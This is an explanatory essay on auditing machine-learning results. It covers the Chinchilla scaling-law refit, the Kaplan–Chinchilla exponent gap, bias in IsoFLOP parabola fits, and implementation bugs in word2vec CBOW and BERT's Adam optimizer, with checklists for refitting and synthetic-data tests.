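The published values here have more digits than the paper prints. Besiroglu and colleagues found the extra digits in comments in the paper's source file, which anyone can download from arXiv.

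The important changes are in $\beta$ and $E$, which each moved by about four standard errors. The fivefold change in $B$ matters less, because $B$ is the size of the data term for a model trained on a single token. That is billions of times less data than any of the runs used, so a small change in $\beta$ produces a large change in $B$. If $D$ is counted in billions of tokens, $B$ is 1.12 in the published law and 1.06 in the refit.

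The refit's residuals cluster tightly around zero, while most of the printed law's residuals fall to one side. The refit predicts 90 percent of the runs better than the printed law does. To measure the difference, Besiroglu and colleagues turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the residuals and calculated the likelihood of the data under each set of constants. The log-likelihood is 562 for the constants as printed, 838 for the more precise constants and 880 for the refit. The difference of 42 between the last two has a p-value of about $10^{-16}$.

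This comparison favors the refit, which was fitted to these 240 runs, while the published law was fitted to a larger set. A second test accounts for this by assuming that the original fit was optimal for the full data and that the 240 runs were a random subset. The two sets of constants should then differ only about as much as the bootstrap fits differ from each other. The p-value under these assumptions is below $10^{-48}$, even with the more precise constants. It is so much smaller than the p-values for individual constants because errors in the constants are strongly correlated. For example, a higher $\beta$ can be offset by a higher $B$, but the published constants are not among the combinations that fit well.

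An exponent like −48 isn't reliable, because it depends on the normal approximation far out in the tail, and the dots in the figure may not be a random subset. But the conclusion would hold at a much weaker level of significance.

For $a$, the refit gives 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so an 80 percent interval is about 0.05 wide. The published interval is roughly 50 times narrower. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching it would take about 2,500 times as much data, or 600,000 runs. (The paper writes this product as 240 × 2,116, which is only 508,000. Either number is over a thousand times what Hoffmann and colleagues had.)

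### Why the original fit was wrong

One cause was that the original code averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed this and said that the averaging had made the optimizer stop early.

Dividing a function by 400 doesn't move its minimum, but it can make an optimizer stop too early. Every slope becomes 400 times smaller, and optimizers usually stop when the slope's magnitude falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose an optimizer minimizes $(x-3)^2$ and stops when that magnitude is below 0.01. It will end within 0.005 of the minimum at $x=3$. If the function is divided by 400, the slope at $x=1.01$ is already small enough for the optimizer to stop there, 1.99 away from the minimum.

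The Huber loss makes the problem worse because its slope never exceeds 0.001. Averaging over runs therefore keeps the slopes for $\ln A$, $\ln B$ and $\ln E$ at or below 0.001 too. The version of L-BFGS in the Python library SciPy has a default stopping threshold of 0.00001, so the slopes would start at no more than 100 times the threshold. Summing over 400 runs would allow the same slopes to be as high as 0.4.

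The shape of the fitting loss adds to the difficulty. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the curvature of a least-squares version of the problem was hundreds of billions of times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The steep directions mostly involve the exponents, and the flat ones mostly involve $A$ and $B$. An optimizer can therefore make all its visible progress on the exponents and stop before it has found the best values for the other constants. Working with logarithms, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

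The published constants look like the result of such a search. The starting grid includes 0.5 for $\ln E$ and 5 for both $\ln A$ and $\ln B$. The published values are 0.53, 6.01 and 6.02, so $A$ and $B$ are almost equal, although nothing in the law requires this. In the refit, $\ln A$ is 6.2 and $\ln B$ is 7.6. The published values are consistent with a search that began at 0.5, 5 and 5 and stopped before moving far, but only the original code could confirm where it began.

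Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. Each bootstrap fit stopped soon after it started, so the 100 estimates were nearly the same. Their spread reflected how little the optimizer had moved, and almost none of the uncertainty in the data.

The second cause was rounding. The paper reports $\alpha$ as 0.34 and $\beta$ as 0.28, which is too coarse for exponents applied to numbers as large as $10^{11}$. Changing $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 multiplies the data term by $(10^{11})^{0.0049}$, an increase of 13 percent. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, rounding all the constants raises the predicted loss from 2.355 to 2.386. This 1.3 percent increase is about 13 times the noise between runs. If the paper had counted tokens in billions, the same rounding of $\beta$ would have changed the data term by only 2.3 percent.

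Averaging is still common. *Ambiguous Fits* describes the standard method with an average and runs it with SciPy's default settings. On four datasets, including 123 of the Chinchilla runs, the fitting loss ended between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible value. The paper doesn't attribute this to averaging, and a better optimizer wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. On synthetic data, the paper found two fits within about 1 percent of the lowest possible fitting loss. Far beyond the range of the data, their forecasts of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75.

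### A reported error in the replication's data

The replication relied on reading a figure correctly, so its data needed checking too. The Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* extracted the figure's dots again, directly from the PDF. Its compute values agreed with the replication's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 percent.

The size axis has no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the center of each text label, and the blogger concluded that they had misjudged the height of the characters. The blogger instead set the scale using the top of the plot, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line labeled "40B".

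The dashed line is at 39.554 billion parameters, which its label rounds to 40 billion. It marks the predicted optimal model size for the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. After Besiroglu explained this, the blogger found the more precise value in the neighboring panel. The coordinates in the replication's code give the same value. They place 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion at equal distances of about 97.418 units, and on that scale the dashed line is at 39.554 billion. The code still labels this point as 40 billion, an error of only about 1 percent at one of five reference points.

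The post still presents its sizes as corrections. The main conclusion would stand even if they were right. With the changed sizes, the bootstrap gives $E = 1.80$, $A = 370$, $B = 2{,}399$, $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.37$, all within about one standard error of the replication's values. The effect on the optimal model size is harder to work out, because the post rounds the exponents to two decimals.

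### What the error does to the recommendation

The formula for $N_{\mathrm{opt}}$ shows how much each mistake matters. The middle column of the table uses Gopher's compute, $5.76\times10^{23}$ operations, which Hoffmann and colleagues also budgeted for Chinchilla. Each cell gives the optimal number of parameters, followed by the tokens per parameter.

| Constants | $10^{19}$ operations | $5.76\times10^{23}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
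|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | 262 million, 24 | 72 billion, 18 | 1,016 billion, 16 |
| Published, more digits | 271 million, 23 | 40 billion, 59 | 424 billion, 93 |
| Published, as printed | 228 million, 32 | 32 billion, 93 | 330 billion, 153 |

Besiroglu and colleagues summarize the ratios as about 20 for the refit and about 70 for the published law. The more precise published constants give a ratio of 70 at around $4\times10^{24}$ operations, seven times Gopher's compute. They also reproduce the dashed line at 40 billion. The printed constants give 32 billion in the printed formula, so a reader who tried them could have noticed that some precision was missing.

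Rounding accounts for 87 percent of the gap in log-likelihood between the printed law and the refit, but early stopping changes the recommended model size more. Early stopping lowers it from 72 billion parameters to 40 billion, and rounding lowers it further to 32 billion. Someone who fixed only the rounding would get residuals that look almost normal but would still recommend a model little more than half the right size.

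The first column shows why the mistake was hard to see. At $10^{19}$ operations, near the bottom of the experiments' range, the recommended model is almost the same whether one uses the more precise published constants or the refit. The difference grows as one extrapolates.

The error did little harm to Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the three methods together that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and chose the upper end partly for practical reasons. If the refit is right, a model with 40 billion parameters would have had a loss only 0.003 higher for the same compute, which is equivalent to wasting about 11 percent of the budget. With 32 billion, the waste would have been about 20 percent. Chinchilla's success against the much larger Gopher couldn't have revealed the error, because a model smaller than Chinchilla, trained on more data, would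 probably have beaten Gopher too.

The refit's agreement with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is less secure than its evidence against the published constants. In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues repeat the fit with the five unusual runs included and report an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the constants they print for this fit ($A = 463.3$, $B = 12{,}530$, $\alpha = 0.345$, $\beta = 0.452$) give 123 billion parameters and about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute. They also imply $a = 0.567$, while the table lists 0.512, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

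Czech and colleagues publish several fits to 217 Chinchilla runs below $10^{21}$ operations, with $\beta$ between 0.41 and 0.46. These fits also imply only 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute, although the team published them to validate software, not to make forecasts. It is reasonable to leave out runs with so few tokens, because nobody would train a large model that way and the law seems to fit them badly. But if five runs out of 245 can change the answer this much, the third method gives only weak support for the figure of 20. Better support comes from the first two methods, which don't depend on this fit.

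*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the optimal ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under three readings of the Chinchilla paper's ambiguous parameter counts. But it used the replication's fitting code, so it doesn't independently check the replication's fitting choices. When extrapolating to budgets of $10^{26}$ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

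### Who used the published constants

The third method is the one that other researchers can most easily reuse. The first two only say how to train a compute-optimal model, while the fitted law predicts the loss for any combination of size and data. On Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list work that relied on the published constants:

- Sardana and colleagues calculated how large a model should be when the cost of serving it to users counts as well as the cost of training.
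- Faiz and colleagues estimated the trade-off between a model's loss and the carbon footprint of training it.
- Corrêa and colleagues chose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model.
- The blogger nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" that developers might run out of text to train on.
- Epoch's own researchers used them to put an upper bound on the compute needed for AI that could replace human researchers, among other things.

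They write that many of these results may need revising, but don't recalculate any. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* used both sets of constants, but nobody seems to have published a recalculation for the work on Epoch's list. Hoffmann and colleagues have not revised their preprint since they posted it in March 2022, so anyone who copies the law from it still gets the rounded constants.

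The argument about running out of text depends on how much a lack of data raises the loss. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, limited data adds 0.25 to the loss under the printed law, and limited size adds 0.05. Under the refit, the figures are 0.13 and 0.05. Gopher was still short of data rather than parameters, but the penalty for limited data is about half as large.

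The work on serving costs depends on how many extra tokens a smaller model needs to match a larger one. A model half the size of the optimal one for Gopher's compute needs 2.4 times as many tokens to match it under the printed law, and 2.5 times under the refit. These ratios are close, so the general advice to train smaller models for longer probably still holds. The specific sizes and token counts are less reliable, because the two laws start from such different optima. For a small model like TeenyTinyLlama, the correction is likely to be modest.

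Other uses don't depend on the constants being right. For example, Czech and colleagues generate artificial data from the rounded law to see whether fitting methods can recover its constants, a test that would work with any realistic values.

### A checklist for refitting

1. Put the printed constants into the paper's own formula and compare the results with its tables and figures. If they disagree, look for more digits in the source files or ask the authors.
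2. Ask for the data. If the authors don't provide it, look for a figure in a vector format and extract the coordinates. Set the scale with more than two reference points, and be suspicious of labels that may be rounded. A second panel showing the same quantity is a good check.
3. Work out how precisely the figure shows each value, and compare this with the noise between training runs.
4. Calculate the fitting loss at the published constants before running an optimizer. If another set of constants gives a clearly lower loss on the same data, find out why.
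5. Add up the losses instead of averaging them, or tighten the stopping threshold to match. Then restart the optimizer from its own answer with a threshold a thousand times stricter. The constants should hardly move.
6. Run a synthetic-data test, using the same model sizes and token counts as the real data and a realistic amount of noise.
7. Plot the residuals against model size, tokens and compute. They should be centered on zero throughout, including at the largest budgets, where extrapolation starts.
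8. Bootstrap the fit, and compare the width of the interval with the number of runs and with other methods. If the bootstrap fits all end close to their starting point, the interval is meaningless.
9. Repeat the fit with and without any unusual runs, and publish both sets of constants.
10. Convert the constants into the decision they are meant to inform, at the scale where someone will use them. Two laws that agree at $10^{19}$ operations can differ by a factor of two or more at $10^{26}$.
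11. Publish the exponents to at least four decimals, and count parameters in millions and tokens in billions so that rounding does less harm.

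## Checking the inputs and the fitting method: Kaplan's law and the parabola fit

The Chinchilla fit failed because the optimizer stopped too early. Even when the optimizer finishes and the fit matches its data closely, the fit can lead to bad decisions if the data are misleading or the method is biased. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues is the best-known example of a fit to misleading data. An example of a biased method is the parabola fit, which several leading laboratories use.

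### Two answers to one question

Kaplan and colleagues measured how the compute-optimal model size grows with the compute budget $C$, and their raw measurements gave $C^{0.88}$. They then corrected for a batch size (the amount of text a model processes per step) that was too large for small models, and settled on $C^{0.73}$. Hoffmann and colleagues later found about $C^{0.5}$. Ten times the compute makes the optimal model 7.6 times as large under Kaplan's raw exponent and 3.2 times as large under Hoffmann's. At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's adjusted law gives a model with about 820 billion parameters, almost 12 times Chinchilla's size, trained on only 120 billion tokens.

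Tomer Porian and colleagues write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But OpenAI didn't follow the law exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the adjusted law gives about 520 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3 has.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate (the optimizer's step size). Kaplan's team raised it from zero over the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then lowered it over 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens (the decay). A model measured early in this schedule has a higher loss than it would with a decay that ended at that point. Training on less data therefore looked less effective than it was.

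For about two years this was almost the only explanation in print, though researchers at DeepSeek suggested in January 2024 that the datasets might also play a part. It was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a badly matched decay raises the loss. If it raises the loss of large and small models about equally, the best model size doesn't change.

### Correcting one setting at a time

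In June 2024 Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's experiment with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and compute budgets of up to $2.6\times10^{19}$ operations. They found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a power law to those sizes. They changed the setup step by step and refitted the law after each change, on two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

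| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | $R^2$, RefinedWeb | Optimal tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

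Kaplan's setup has the highest $R^2$ in the table and a narrow 95 percent interval, from 0.82 to 0.85, so choosing the law that fits most closely would have meant choosing the worst one.

The last layer of a language model uses a large matrix to turn an internal vector into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this matrix out of both the parameter count and the compute. They had decided not to count the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but the last layer does a full matrix multiplication. Porian and colleagues suspect that the last layer's compute was left out because Kaplan's models used the same matrix for both jobs.

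Leaving out the last layer omits 94 percent of the parameters of the smallest model in the reproduction, but only 8 percent of the largest model's. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5. The omission understates the smallest model's size and compute by a factor of almost 16, and the largest model's by a factor of only 1.09. The line between the two points then has a slope of 0.60. The omission also understates the compute that extra tokens require in small models, which steepens the curve further. So the shortcut $C \approx 6ND$ requires $N$ to include the last layer, in addition to the condition on context length.

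The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than 79 million parameters would finish training before the warmup ended. At small budgets, it therefore seemed best to train smaller models on more tokens, to get past the warmup. At larger budgets, the optimal model size then grew fast while the optimal number of tokens grew slowly. Porian and colleagues instead used one warmup token per parameter. They point out that the problem is visible in one of Kaplan's graphs, where the optimal number of steps is close to or below 3,000 at many budgets.

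Matching the decay to each run's length, as Hoffmann's team had recommended, moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The optimal runs at these budgets never use more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point Kaplan's schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so his small runs had in effect used a constant rate. The final setup also uses a constant rate and gives 0.497, so decay isn't needed to find the right exponent. Decay is still worth using because it lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets.

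Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if the learning rate "schedule" they wrote about includes the warmup. But the figure they cite as evidence varies only the decay, and later authors took them to mean the decay.

The last correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and Adam's $\beta_2$ for each model size. With Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens, small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The tuned batches were as small as 41,000 tokens. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 did badly with them because it averages the squared gradients over too few steps. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.99 helped, which agrees with the theory that Adam needs a higher $\beta_2$ when batches are small.

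Since the tuned runs use no decay, the effect of tuning is the drop from 0.602 to 0.497, not the drop from 0.571 to 0.497. The last layer accounts for 0.129 of the total change, the warmup for 0.104 and the tuning for 0.105. These shares could depend on the order of the corrections, though the share for tuning changes little. When the team tuned the optimizer and put the other two mistakes back, the exponent was 0.717, so tuning first lowers it by 0.118, compared with 0.105 when tuning comes last.

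That experiment is also the best evidence for the whole explanation. Kaplan's correction for batch size should have had about the same effect as tuning, and it gave an exponent of 0.73. The proposed causes therefore reproduce both of Kaplan's exponents and Hoffmann's.

The team tuned the small models on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored the result they got. They estimated that ideal tuning at every token-to-parameter ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value.

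Checking only the loss would have missed these errors. The long warmup and large batches made the loss too high for the compute, and leaving out the last layer made the compute too low. In the reproduction, these effects nearly cancel, so the first and last setups give almost the same curve of loss against compute, even though they lead to different choices of which model to train.

### The same gap from arithmetic

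Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song reached a similar conclusion in the same month with almost no experiments. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, they start from the Chinchilla law and ask what Kaplan would have found if it were true. They first relate total parameters to non-embedding parameters $n$, using the model shapes in Hoffmann's paper:

$$N \approx n + 47{,}491\,n^{1/3}.$$

They then rewrite the law in terms of $n$ and generate artificial training curves for models in Kaplan's range, 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. Fitting a power law to the best curves gives an exponent of 0.74 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's.

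The true relationship between $n$ and compute isn't a power law. With Epoch AI's constants, the local slope on logarithmic axes is 0.76 for the smallest models and rises to about 0.98 near 2 million parameters. It then falls to 0.85 at 10 million, where embeddings make up half the model, and to 0.53 at 1.5 billion, approaching 0.51 as models grow larger. A straight line fits this range well enough to look like a power law, but it doesn't reliably predict the relationship beyond that range.

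Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, with up to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Hoffmann's explanation predicts that the exponent should fall when each model is trained with several learning-rate decay schedules, as Hoffmann had done, instead of one, as Kaplan had done, but it rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49.

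In both accounts, the counting matters most, but they differ on how much it explains. In the calculation, counting alone produces the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.73, which leaves nothing for the warmup to explain. I give more weight to Porian and colleagues on this point, because they trained models at about Kaplan's scale, with roughly a thousand times the compute of the other experiments. The calculation also has the weakness of extending the Chinchilla law to models tens of thousands of times smaller than any that Hoffmann's team trained. Still, it used only published information, so anyone could have done it in 2022.

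### Why a fitted parabola misses the minimum

Hoffmann's second method is often called IsoFLOP fitting. For each compute budget, researchers plot the loss against the logarithm of the model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point, the vertex, as the optimal size. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of the optimal sizes and the budgets. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among the organizations that have used it.

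The trouble is that the curve isn't a parabola. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the optimal size. If the Chinchilla law holds, the loss at a fixed budget is

$$L(x) = E + P e^{-\alpha x} + Q e^{\beta x}, \qquad \alpha P = \beta Q,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the size and data terms at the optimum. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the curve is symmetric and the vertex is in the right place. If $\alpha$ is larger, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola can't do that, so the best-fitting one shifts sideways.

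Three models are enough to see this. With the rounded Chinchilla constants and $10^{20}$ operations, the optimal size is 645 million parameters. A model of that size has a loss of 2.600, one 16 times smaller has 2.974, and one 16 times larger has 2.935. The parabola through these points has its vertex just under 700 million, about 8 percent too high, even though the losses have no noise and one of the points is the optimum itself.

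More models reduce the error but don't remove it. With 15 evenly spaced sizes, the error in the logarithm of the optimal size is approximately

$$\frac{(\alpha-\beta)\,h^2}{9},$$

where $h$ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the grid extends on each side. Czech and colleagues report an error in the intercept of 0.3 percent for a grid that extends to twice the optimal size and 4.1 percent for one that extends to 16 times. (The 4.1 percent is the error in the logarithm of the intercept. The recommended number of tokens is 5.1 percent too low.) For a law with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, the error in tokens grows from 1.7 to 23 percent.

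The compute budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the vertex is off by the same factor at every budget. On logarithmic axes, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The error is therefore in the intercept, not the exponent, and a researcher who checks only the exponent would miss it.

Another problem is that nobody knows in advance where to center a real grid. If every grid is off-center by the same factor, the intercept is wrong again, even when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. If the offset grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too. Narrowing the grids reduces the bias from asymmetry but increases the bias from bad centering, and widening them does the reverse.

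### The estimate for Llama 3

Czech and colleagues estimated what this would cost for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and took $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations to train. They recovered the data from a figure in Meta's paper and fitted parabolas to it, which gave the same exponent as Meta's for the number of tokens, 0.537. They then fitted the full five-constant law to the same points. Compared with that fit, the parabola method's token count was about 60 percent too high, which would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or \$1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of \$412,000 to \$2.9 million.

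A 60 percent error in model size wastes little compute because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If the model size is off by a factor $r$, the wasted share of the compute is roughly $\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)(\ln r)^2$. When the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 0.6, a 60 percent error ($r = 1.6$) wastes about 6.6 percent of the compute. A 5 percent error, like the one on the wide grid, wastes less than 0.1 percent.

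The 6.5 percent estimate assumes the direct fit is correct, though, and nobody has trained the model that is optimal under that fit. The figure is the difference between two extrapolations from the same small runs. Asymmetry can't explain much of it, because the fitted exponents for Llama 3 are almost equal. When the team simulated data from that fitted law, with grids that drifted off-center by up to a factor of three, the waste was only 0.2 percent.

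Discarding points far to one side of a curve's minimum, and budgets at which the curve is nearly flat, removes most of the gap. This suggests that badly placed points in the real experiment distort the parabola fits, but it doesn't prove that the direct fit is right. On the Chinchilla data, the same comparison gives a waste of 37.9 percent, which filtering reduces to 12.5 percent. But direct fits to that data imply only 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute, so the direct fit, which the comparison uses as its standard, may be wrong there.

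The argument against relying on parabolas alone still holds, because fitting the law directly needn't be hard. For fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the law is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. A program then has to search only over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which it can do on a fine grid.

### Which input errors matter

Even the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper are uncertain. Its appendix lists the shapes and sizes of 50 models. For the smallest model, applying the standard formula to the listed shape gives 42 million parameters, but the paper lists 44 million. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reports that the listed size differs from the formula's result for every model, by 3.6 to 15.2 percent. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduces 44 of the 50 listed sizes.

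The rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds under all three readings, although the ratio falls slightly as compute grows. For every tenfold increase in compute, it falls by 0.6 tokens per parameter with the standard formula and by 1.2 with the printed sizes, but the uncertainty is too large to choose between these two figures.

To find out what would break the rule, the same paper deliberately changed the sizes in four ways and repeated the fit:

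| Change to the parameter counts | Effect on the fit | Effect on optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by one factor | $A$ changes, exponents don't | Level shifts, trend stays flat |
| Add or subtract a constant | $\alpha$ ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 | Trend tilts with compute |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | $\alpha$ changes in inverse proportion | Trend tilts with compute |
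| Random noise | Much wider intervals, slightly lower $\alpha$ | Higher and much less certain |

An error of the same percentage at every model size is fairly harmless. If every parameter count were 15 percent too high, the ratio would fall from 20 to about 17.5 at all budgets. But an error whose percentage changes with size alters the exponent, and extrapolation magnifies the effect. Leaving out the last layer causes this second kind of error because it subtracts a roughly constant number of parameters. The largest constants in the test were about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model. With $\beta$ near its refitted value, the extreme values of $\alpha$ would make the optimal model size grow as $C^{0.65}$ or $C^{0.43}$ instead of about $C^{0.5}$.

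The paper concludes that practitioners can rely on Chinchilla's advice. That is reasonable for parameter counts, but the tests varied nothing else. Including or excluding five unusual runs changes the answer more than any of the three readings does.

### What scaling-law papers leave out

Readers can only check inputs that the authors describe. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 fit a scaling law. Only 40 describe how the models were trained, 36 define the variables in their equations, and 28 describe the fitting. Just 17 provide checkpoints (saved copies of the models) or the measured scores. Most of the papers don't test their law in any meaningful way, such as on a larger model.

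The survey found no description of the fitting method in Kaplan's paper, and its attempts to fit his formula for the loss to other data repeatedly gave a recommended dataset size of one data point. But Kaplan and colleagues did state their batch size, their warmup and their decision to leave out embeddings, which made the later diagnosis possible. If a paper did not report its warmup, it could have the same flaw and no one would be able to tell.

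The survey's refits of existing training runs show how much the unreported choices can matter. Above $10^{22}$ operations, the fitted optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when the fit included only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when it included only runs with at least 22. In both cases, the choice of runs largely determined the result.

The optimizer's starting point can also affect the fit. An optimizer run on the data recovered from the figure returned nearly the published Chinchilla constants when it started from them, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Someone replicating a result should therefore never start only from the published values.

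### The synthetic-data test

A synthetic-data test separates errors in the fitting method from errors in the measurements. The researcher invents a law, generates data from it and checks whether the fitting method recovers its constants. The test needs no training runs and takes a few hours at most.

1. Choose constants close to the expected ones, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ clearly different. Calculate a loss for every model size and token count in the real experiment, including any off-center grids.
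2. Run the complete analysis on these losses without adding noise. Any error now comes from the method.
3. Compare the recommended model size and number of tokens with the true optimum at the budget where someone will use the law. Checking only the exponent isn't enough.
4. Add noise of a realistic size and repeat the fit a few hundred times. Look at the worst results as well as the average, since a real study happens only once. An 80 percent interval should contain the true value about 80 percent of the time.
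5. Repeat the test with other plausible constants, fewer budgets and narrower or wider grids.
6. Introduce a suspected mistake, such as leaving out the embeddings, and see whether the disputed result appears.

The choice of constants in the first step matters. When Czech and colleagues set both exponents to 0.31 and centered every grid perfectly, the parabola method recovered the exponent to within a hundred-billionth of a percent. A researcher who tested only this case would have concluded that the method was exact.

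Noise also changes how the methods rank. On a deliberately difficult law with a true exponent of 0.25 for model size, parabola estimates were off by up to 716 percent. Direct fits that started from one random point were off by up to 296 percent, and those that used Hoffmann's grid of starting points by up to 44 percent. Much of the noise in that test was stronger than in real experiments, but with realistic noise, equal exponents and perfect centering, the parabola estimates still had about eight times the variance of the direct ones.

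The test can't reveal a mistake in the training. Warmup doesn't affect losses calculated from a formula, so Kaplan's analysis could have passed every step and still given 0.88. Finding such a mistake requires real training runs that change one setting at a time. These runs take little compute compared with the large runs they help plan. All the experiments by Porian and colleagues together took $3\times10^{21}$ operations, about half a percent of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

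## Checking that code computes the stated equation

Readers can check a paper's proofs, formulas and fits on the page, but the program that runs the training may compute something other than the printed equation. Most researchers import this code from a shared library, so one wrong line can affect many papers. Such errors are hard to notice because the program doesn't crash and the loss still goes down. The method looks worse or less stable than it is, and other researchers then publish explanations for the poor results.

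### A missing division in word2vec

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns a vector for every word from ordinary text. It offers two training methods. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the words around a gap and uses the average to predict the missing word. Skip-gram uses one word to predict each of its neighbors. CBOW is much faster, but Mikolov found that it produced worse vectors, and other groups later found the same.

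İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020), in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, put most of the difference down to a mistake in the code. (Stratos was also a co-author of a 2015 paper that had reported CBOW's weakness.) With $C$ context words, the average is

$$v_c = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} v_j,$$

so moving one word's vector moves the average by only $1/C$ as much. The slope of the loss $L$ for a single vector is therefore

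$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_c}.$$

The original program leaves out the $1/C$, and so do the Gensim and fastText libraries. In the phrase "the dog laughed", where "dog" is the word to predict, the vectors for "the" and "laughed" both move twice as far as they should.

This error differs from a higher learning rate in two ways. Its size keeps changing, because the original program and Gensim choose the width of the context at random for each word they predict. It also affects only the context vectors. Each word has a second vector for when it is the word to predict, and those updates are correct, so the combined update points in the wrong direction. İrsoy and colleagues derive a formula for the angle between this update and the correct one, assuming that the correct gradients for all the vectors are equally long. The formula gives about 35 degrees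 for five context words and five "negative examples" (random wrong words that the method learns to reject).

They wrote their own program, kōan, and trained it on Wikipedia with and without the missing factor. The scores below are averages over five tests of word similarity and analogy.

| Program | Skip-gram | CBOW without $1/C$ | CBOW with $1/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensim | 66.6 | 64.0 | not tested |
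| kōan | 66.0 | 64.7 | 68.9 |

In a test of finding names in text, Gensim's CBOW vectors scored 4 points below its skip-gram vectors, while the gap in kōan was 0.4 points. The evidence that the correction helps CBOW is stronger than the evidence that CBOW beats skip-gram, because the team tuned the learning rate for CBOW but kept Gensim's default for skip-gram.

The correction didn't help on every task. Gensim's faulty vectors did better than the corrected ones at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (86.7 against 85.3 percent) and at judging whether a sentence answers a question (70.7 against 68.6). An earlier study with tuned settings and far more training text had also found that fastText's CBOW beat skip-gram in several languages despite the missing factor.

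People who chose skip-gram because of the reported difference spent more than three times as long on training as they would have with CBOW. Some users had spotted the mistake before 2020. İrsoy and colleagues link to two reports of it on Gensim's issue tracker and one on fastText's. FastText has an option that applies the division, but it is off by default for CBOW. The general view was still that CBOW was the weaker method.

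### BERT's missing bias correction

Adam corrects its running averages for starting at zero by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. The optimizer that Google released with its language model BERT skips both divisions, which multiplies every step by

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

With the default constants, this factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at 6.6 around step 12, and falls to 3.2 by step 100 and 1.3 by step 1,000.

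The first thousand steps hardly matter in a long training run, but people mostly used BERT by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on a labeled dataset, often a small one. In one such dataset, RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so three passes in batches of 32 take about 234 steps. The usual schedule raises the learning rate for the first tenth of training and then lowers it, so the rate peaks around step 23. Without the correction, the steps are six times too large at that point and still 2.2 times too large at the end.

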